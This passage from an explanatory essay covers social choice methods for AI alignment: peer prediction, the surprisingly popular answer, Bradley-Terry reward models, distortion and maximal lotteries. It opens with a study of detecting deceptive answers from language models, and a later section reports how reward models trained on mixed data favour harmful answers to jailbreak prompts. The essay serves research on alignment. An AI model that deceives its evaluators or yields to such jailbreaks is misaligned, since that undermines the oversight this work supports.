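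Weaker experts often did better. Qiu and colleagues' explanation is that a weak expert relies on a participant's answer and predicts badly if it is deceptive, while an expert that can solve the problem alone learns little from the answer. But in a test of how well scores tracked the correctness of individual answers, the correlation was 0.19 with a half-billion-parameter expert and −0.16 with a seven-billion-parameter one, while an ordinary judge of the larger size reached 0.24. The correlation between average scores and average accuracy also varied by subject, from 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. The method looks promising for detecting deception by models much stronger than the expert, but it is not yet a general measure of truth.

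### The surprisingly popular answer

Peer prediction rewards people for honest answers but doesn't determine which answer to accept when most people are honestly wrong. For that case, *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes asking people for their own answer and a prediction of how others will answer, then choosing the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

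Their best-known example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but only about a third of a group of MIT students answered correctly, according to RetailWire. Princeton Engineering explains that people who said "yes" expected most others to agree, and people who said "no" also expected many "yes" votes because they knew others would make the mistake. "No" was the surprisingly popular answer because it got a larger share of the votes than people had predicted.

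To see why this works, suppose people know that 90% would say "yes" if Philadelphia were the capital, and 67% would if it were not, because it is a large and famous city. Nobody is certain which is true, so everyone predicts a share between the two. If both cases seemed equally likely beforehand, the average prediction is 78%. The actual share is 67%, so "yes" gets fewer votes than predicted, "no" gets more, and "no" wins. In general, people underestimate support for the correct answer because they allow for the possibility that it is false, in which case fewer people would give it.

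This argument relies on the strong assumptions that people agree on how votes would divide in each case, reason correctly from their own evidence, and report honestly. But the rule needs only one question, whereas the methods that estimate voters' reliability need many. Prelec and colleagues prove that, under the same assumptions, choosing the most popular or the most confident answer can fail. In their tests, the rule made 22.2% fewer errors than choosing the answer with the highest average confidence, according to MIT News.

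Voters who want "yes" to win can manipulate the rule by voting "yes" and predicting that nobody else will. In the example, "yes" would win if about 13% of voters did this. Han and colleagues describe a mechanism by Schoenebeck and Tao that uses surprisingly popular answers and makes honesty an approximate equilibrium, even for groups of voters acting together.

Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Majority Voting* that, for language models, choosing the surprisingly popular answer did worse than a majority vote. They simulated four models that answer two-option questions with accuracies of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. The majority was right 85.1% of the time and the surprisingly popular answer 79.9%. An "inverse" version of the rule, which uses the predictions that would follow if each model had given a different answer, was right 90.5% of the time.

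With four voters and two options, these rules differ only in how they break two-to-two ties. The majority rule picks at random, the original rule favours the models that agree less with the others, and the inverse rule favours those that agree more. The inverse rule therefore resembles the earlier method of trusting voters who are near the rest, and it has the same weakness when models share errors.

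Ai and colleagues suggest that the original rule fails because language models have fewer systematic biases than people. A simpler explanation is that they calculated the models' predictions of each other's answers from how often the models agreed across many questions, after shuffling the answer labels, instead of asking the models for predictions. Predictions calculated this way can't reflect that Philadelphia is a tempting wrong answer to a particular question, which is the kind of knowledge the rule was designed to use. The result leaves open whether it would help to ask models directly how other models will answer.

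On real questions, with four strong models, the inverse rule improved on majority voting by about one percentage point or less. On MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, the inverse rule scored 90.0%, majority voting 89.3%, and the best single model 91.0%.

### Raters who want to change the result

Payments for honesty work best when people don't care what happens to their answers. Han and colleagues give this as one reason such payments don't suit voting, where people do care about the outcome. Someone who rates AI answers to push a model towards a political view or a product may gain more from misreporting than any payment could offset.

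The aggregation rule can limit how far a rater who misreports can move the result. Suppose five people score an answer 4, 6, 6, 7 and 7 out of 10. If the rater who gave 4 reports 1 instead, the average falls from 6 to 5.4, but the median stays at 6. Under the median, a single rater who wants the result as close as possible to their own score has no reason to exaggerate, though three raters working together could set the median to any score they chose.

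Comparisons are harder to protect from misreporting. When raters compare only two answers and the majority decides, a rater who wants one of them to win can do no better than vote for it. But a reward model combines comparisons among many answers into one set of scores, so a rater who wants one answer to outscore its main rival can lower the rival's score by ranking it below an answer they know is worse.

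## Human feedback in AI training as noisy votes

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developer trains a reward model, usually a neural network, to predict these choices, and then trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, point out that this method assumes there is a true reward function, which the raters' choices reflect apart from noise. On that assumption, each comparison is a noisy vote about a ground truth.

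### Fitting one hidden score

The usual noise model is the Bradley-Terry model, which we used earlier for finding the top k from comparisons. If two answers a and b have scores r(a) and r(b), a rater picks a with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(b)))).

Training looks for the scores that minimise the sum, over all comparisons, of

log(1 + e^(−(r(winner) − r(loser)))).

Each term is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the rater's choice. If the choices are conditionally independent, the scores that minimize the sum of these terms are the maximum likelihood estimate. For example, if one answer beats another in 75 of 100 comparisons, the best fit is a score gap of log 3, or about 1.10, because that gap predicts a 75% win rate.

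The fit recovers the true scores if all raters judge on one shared scale, their errors are independent and follow the formula, and there are enough comparisons. It recovers only the differences between scores, because adding the same number to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, note that the best fit is unique apart from this shift if every answer has won at least once against every other. If each rater's errors are correlated across their own comparisons, the fit converges more slowly but to the same scores, as long as there are many raters and they err independently of one another.

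A bias that all raters share is more serious. Suppose one answer has a true quality of 1.0 and another 1.5, but every rater overrates the first by 0.8 because it is longer. The longer answer then wins 57% of the time, and the reward model learns that it is better by 0.3. More comparisons only make this wrong estimate more precise. As with AI judges that all overrate long answers, the votes alone can't reveal the bias.

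### What the score means when raters differ

Raters may not share a scale. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity. It proves that when all pairs are compared equally often and each answer can have its own score, the fitted scores rank the answers in Borda order, that is, by each answer's average share of wins against the others.

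*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that answers that win more often on average get higher scores. At the best fit, a tiny change to one answer's score can't improve the total. Setting the slope to zero shows that each answer's average predicted win rate must equal its average actual win rate. This predicted rate is an increasing function of the answer's score, and the function is the same for every answer, so an answer with a higher actual rate must have a higher score.

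Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. All of them answer consistently.

| Comparison | Raters who prefer the first answer | Reward model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

On average, A wins 60% of its comparisons, B 70% and C 20%. If we set A's score to 0, the fitted scores are 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C. The reward model therefore ranks B first and predicts that most raters prefer B to A, although most raters rank A first.

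*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives the same example using five people's favourite colours. It argues that C should not affect whether A or B scores higher. If raters had compared only A and B, the reward model would have scored A higher, and adding C did not change anyone's preference between the two.

The result also depends on choices that a developer might consider merely technical. With these two groups, A comes first only if more than two-thirds of raters put it first. If the pairs are drawn at random from a pool of answers, B comes first only when C makes up more than a fifth of the pool. A language model that produces many paraphrases of C can therefore change which of A and B gets the higher score. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers with many near-copies, but someone has to decide how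 similar answers must be to count as near-copies.

Many developers also show each comparison to several raters and keep only the majority's choice. With three randomly chosen raters per comparison, B would still come first here, but with five, A would. Halpern and colleagues point out that fitting the majority choices ranks answers by how many other answers each one beats in a majority vote, which is a different voting rule from Borda.

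Training the language model can then turn a small gap in scores into a large difference in behaviour. The trained model must usually stay close to the original one, and in the ideal case it gives each answer a probability proportional to

original probability × e^(s × score),

where s sets how strongly training pursues the score. If the original model gives A, B and C equally often, then at s = 1 the trained model gives B 51% of the time and A 38%. At s = 10 it gives B 95% of the time.

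### Mistakes or different values

If the raters are all trying to judge the same quality and some are mistaken, B may be the right choice, because it is the maximum likelihood estimate of the best answer if mistakes follow the Bradley-Terry formula. But under the Mallows model, with 100 raters, A is more likely to be the best as long as raters order a pair correctly at least about 50.5% of the time. The table also suggests that the Bradley-Terry formula is wrong here. The formula gives each answer one hidden score, so if A usually beats B and B always beats C, A should beat C almost every time, but A wins only 60% of those comparisons.

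If the raters want different things, nobody is mistaken, and B is a compromise that everyone ranks first or second, while 40% rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as rewarding broad acceptability, and mention the old criticism that it favours bland options over distinctive ones. A developer might well want such a compromise, but one who believes they are measuring quality makes it without having decided to.

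Whether B is better than A on average depends on how strongly people feel. Suppose the larger group values A at 1, B at 0.9 and C at 0, and the smaller group values B at 1, C at 0.5 and A at 0. Then B averages 0.94 and A averages 0.60. But if the larger group values B at only 0.1, and the smaller group values C at 0.9 and A at 0.8, then A averages 0.92 and B averages 0.46. Each group ranks the answers the same way in both cases, so if people always pick the answer they value more, their comparisons will also be the same.

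Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a chatbot that advises school students about college. Most of the students who give feedback come from richer families and prefer answers that don't mention the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. The reward model therefore learns to give lower scores to answers that mention the grant. This makes most users slightly better off but leaves those who need the grant much worse off. It would be wrong to treat the poorer students' choices as noise, because those students know what is useful to them.

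Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average values from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. They also show that the Bradley-Terry fit succeeds if, roughly, raters' deviations from the average value are random, independent and equally spread for every answer. The grant violates this condition because opinions about it vary far more than opinions about most other content.

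### Telling the two apart

Overall win rates can't show whether disagreement comes from mistakes or values. If 60% of choices favour A over B, perhaps every rater is unsure and picks A 60% of the time, or 60% of raters always pick A and the rest always pick B. Asking each rater the same question twice would help distinguish these cases. Unsure raters would repeat their first choice only 52% of the time, while decided raters would always repeat it. The second asking should come some time after the first, or raters may remember their earlier answer and repeat it.

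Asking the same rater different questions can also help. If each rater compared A with B and then A with C, and each choice independently had a 60% chance of favouring A, 36% of raters would pick A both times, whereas with the two groups in the example, 60% would. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain conditions, two comparisons per rater are enough to work out the whole mix of rater types.

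But even a stable group of raters may share a misconception rather than a value. Someone who believes a safe medicine is dangerous will consistently reject answers that recommend it. Developers can also tell the raters the relevant facts and see who changes their mind. If the 40% who dislike A still dislike it once everyone agrees on the facts, values are the more likely explanation. These tests require developers to record who made each comparison, but reward models usually learn from anonymous, pooled data.

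Siththaranjan and colleagues tested a way to detect hidden context without such records. Their reward model predicts a spread of possible scores for each answer instead of one number. They trained it on an Anthropic dataset in which half of the comparisons asked for the more helpful answer and half for the less harmful one. In one version of the method, the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data alone and 77% for the harmlessness data alone, but only 53% for the two combined. The method therefore detected that something was missing, but it can't identify what, because random mistakes would also widen the spread.

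Mixing the two instructions made the reward model more likely to favour harmful answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to trick a model into giving such answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 25% of the jailbreaks, compared with 4% for a model trained only on the harmlessness data. The better version of the new method reduced the 25% to 13% by using the low end of the predicted spread as an answer's score. Its accuracy in judging helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

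### Choosing the rule openly

Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should use social choice theory to decide whose feedback to collect, in what form, and how to combine it. In their example with 23 voters and three options, three voting rules each pick a different winner. Four voters rank the options X > Y > Z, four X > Z > Y, nine Y > Z > X, four Z > X > Y, and two Z > Y > X. Z wins under the Borda count. X wins if the option with the fewest first places is repeatedly eliminated. The majorities form a cycle, and Y wins under ranked pairs, which here ignores the narrowest majority.

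A reward model fitted to these voters' comparisons would put Z first, and its developer might never learn that other reasonable rules give different results. Conitzer and colleagues think choosing the rule openly would be fairer and make people more willing to accept the system. They also expect feedback from a more diverse group to be more accurate on questions of fact, so their proposal doesn't depend on all disagreement being about values. But the developer still has to choose a rule, which is the hardest step. Arrow's impossibility theorem, which they discuss, shows that every rule for combining rankings of three or more options lacks some attractive property.

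One way to choose is to list the properties that matter most. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, accept maximum likelihood as a method for noisy estimates of a common truth but not for legitimate differences of opinion. For the latter, they propose two axioms:

- Pareto optimality: if every rater prefers one answer to another, the reward model should score it higher.
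- Pairwise majority consistency: if the majority choices on all pairs fit together into one ranking, the reward model should produce that ranking.

The 60/40 example breaks the second axiom, because the majorities rank the answers A, B, C and the reward model ranks them B, A, C. It satisfies the first axiom, as the Borda order always does. But real reward models can't set each answer's score independently, because they also have to score answers that no rater has seen. Ge and colleagues prove that when a reward model computes scores as a weighted sum of an answer's features, the usual training can break both axioms.

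In their example, each answer has two features, x and y. The larger group of raters prefers a high x + y, and the smaller group prefers a low x. Three answers have features (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0), which the larger group ranks in that order and the smaller group in reverse. The best-fitting scores are evenly spaced, and the reward model, a weighted sum of the features, can produce them only by giving y zero weight. The example then adds a near-identical copy of each answer, with the copy of the last one at (−0.01, 0.02). Both groups slightly prefer this copy to the original, but the reward model scores it lower because its x is lower. The two answers are so similar that getting their order wrong adds almost nothing to the training loss.

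In a follow-up, *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) prove that a more flexible reward model does not always solve this problem. Pareto optimality can still fail for polynomials of any fixed degree and for small neural networks of any fixed width above one, with limits on the size of their weights. They find a remedy for weighted sums in an idealised setting, where the compared answers differ by the same amount and in every direction equally often, but majority consistency can fail even then. They suggest that developers might prevent some violations by choosing better comparisons, without changing the training method.

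Hollender and Kraiczy treat written principles as the voters, which makes unanimity more realistic, because hundreds of raters will seldom all agree but one answer can easily be both more helpful and less toxic than another. A unanimous choice is both strong evidence and a clear preference, so violating Pareto optimality is a fault under either reading of the votes. Violating majority consistency is a fault only if the developer wants the majority's ranking. These theorems show that violations are possible, but not how common they are in large reward models.

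Ge and colleagues construct another rule that satisfies both axioms for weighted sums. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents a training method that violated these axioms less often than the Bradley-Terry fit did on real and synthetic data.

### How much average value can be lost

Gölz and colleagues judge training methods by the average value that users get from the trained model. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest average value any permitted model could achieve to the average value the method achieves. A distortion of 1 is perfect. Each user values each answer between 0 and 1 and chooses between answers according to the Bradley-Terry formula, with the difference in value multiplied by a number β. At β = 10, a user who values one answer 0.1 more than another picks it 73% of the time, and a user who values it 1 more almost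 always picks it.

If all users had the same values, enough comparisons would reveal them and the distortion would be 1. With different users who each make one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

which is about 5 at β = 10. To see why, suppose 31.6% of users value one special answer at 1 and all other answers at 0. The rest value the special answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. The special answer then has an average value of 0.316 and each of the others 0.068. But every comparison comes out 50:50, because the minority's choices are only slightly more predictable than the majority's, although they care ten times as much. No method can find the special answer from these comparisons except by luck.

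The guarantee is weaker for RLHF. If training doesn't limit how far the model can move from the original, the distortion is at most the square of the expression above, or about 25 at β = 10, and for large β it can be at least about β. Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users compare answers from two language models, ranks models using the same fit, so its top model is not necessarily the most useful on average.

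When the trained model has to stay close to the original, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β. In a version of the paper's example with β = 10, nearly all users value answer 1 at 0.1, answer 2 at 0 and answer 3 at 1. Two users in 10,000 value answer 2 at 1 and the other two answers at 0. On average, answer 1 is worth 500 times as much as answer 2. But if almost all comparisons are with answer 3, the reward model scores answer 2 higher, because its few supporters give it slightly more wins than answer 1 gets. This matters only if the original model almost never gives answer 3, because training can then only shift probability from answer 1 to answer 2 instead of moving it to answer 3.

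With these numbers, the reversal happens only if answer 3 appears in the comparison data more than about 20,000 times as often as each of the others. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a 2026 reply that shares one author with the original paper, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues show that the exponential losses come from such mismatches. They study RLHF with a cap on the scores. When the comparisons come from the same distribution of answers as the original model's output, distortion grows only in proportion to β, which is the best possible up to a constant factor. In a typical case with a mismatch, it grows roughly as β times the logarithm of the mismatch. The paper's plain-language summary concludes that RLHF doesn't usually break down just because users differ.

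The reply answers a question that Gölz and colleagues had left open, and the two papers are compatible. Developers can limit the damage by collecting comparisons of answers that their own model tends to write. But at β = 10, even the best possible guarantee is only a fifth of the achievable average value. Both papers also assume that a value of 0.5 to one person counts the same as 0.5 to another, which is a value judgement.

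### Maximal lotteries

Gölz and colleagues find that another method, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves the lowest possible distortion with or without the limit on how far the model can move. The method replaces the single score with a competition between two copies of the model to write the answer that a random rater would prefer, and trains them toward a Nash equilibrium.

Without the limit, the equilibrium is a maximal lottery, a voting rule that returns probabilities instead of a winner. If we draw one answer from a maximal lottery and another from any other lottery, on average at least as many raters will prefer the first as prefer the second. In the 60/40 example, A beats each of the others, so the lottery always picks A. For the 23 voters above, X beats Y by one vote, Y beats Z by three and Z beats X by seven. The lottery picks Y with probability 7/11, X with 3/11 and Z with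 1/11, so on average it ties with each of the three.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues recommend maximal lotteries because they respect majorities, handle cycles without an arbitrary choice, and offer some protection against irrelevant options. Adding exact copies of an answer doesn't change the outcome, but Halpern and colleagues warn that adding near-copies can.

Respecting majorities also has drawbacks. In the 60/40 example, 40% of users would always get the answer they like least. The chatbot would still omit the Pell Grant information if it had to choose between including and omitting it, because most users prefer to omit it and the lottery follows the majority when there are only two options. Low distortion is a worst-case guarantee, so RLHF can still benefit users more on average in a particular case. If the raters are trying to find a single true answer, choosing randomly among several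 is less likely to be right than always giving the most probable one.

Developers who know each person's preferences can set the trade-off directly. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows how to find the model with the highest average value subject to a limit on the harm to any person or group. The method assumes that everyone's values are weighted sums of the same known features. It could protect the students who need the grant, but only if the developer decides that they need protecting.

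### Several reward models

A developer could keep both groups' views instead of choosing between A and B. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) proposes training several reward models and giving each a weight. For every pair of answers, the total weight of the models that score the first answer higher should match the share of raters who prefer it. In the 60/40 example, one model with weight 0.6 would rank the answers A, B, C, and another with weight 0.4 would rank them B, C, A.

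The method doesn't need to know who the raters are or group them beforehand. Bringing the average mismatch below ε takes at most a constant divided by ε models. Leaving out models with extreme preferences makes little difference to the match.

However, reward models can match the raters' choices without matching their views. If half of the raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, every comparison between two answers is split 50:50. Two reward models with the rankings A, C, B and B, C, A would together produce the same splits. Both of these rankings are coherent, but no rater holds either of them. Recording which choices came from the same rater could rule this out.

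Whether a calibrated set of models is desirable again depends on why raters disagree. If 30% of raters pick the wrong answer to a sum, 30% of the weight will go to models that reward the wrong answer. For questions about values, Halpern and colleagues suggest that a system could use the set to show users several answers, combine those answers into a statement that most people accept, let each user choose a model, or pick a model at random each time.

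### Sets of acceptable answers

For many prompts, several answers are acceptable, so the ground truth is a set. Comparisons alone can't recover this set because they give only differences between scores, which are not enough to tell whether all the answers are acceptable or none are. For example, a forced choice between two dangerous answers still produces a preferred one.

Approval ballots provide the missing information. Conitzer and colleagues list them as a possible form of feedback. The threshold rule for hidden sets would apply if acceptability is a matter of fact and someone can estimate the raters' error rates. Conitzer and colleagues also suggest rules that choose a committee of answers, which the system could present to the user as a list.

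Suppose the list has room for two answers. Sixty raters approve of answers 1 and 2, and 40 approve only of answer 3. If exactly two answers are correct and the raters are equally reliable, the best estimate is answers 1 and 2, which have the most approvals. If all three are acceptable and the raters have different values, the Chamberlin-Courant rule would pair answer 3 with one of the other two, so that every rater approves of an answer on the list. The ballots are the same in both cases, so the developer has to decide which case applies before choosing a rule.
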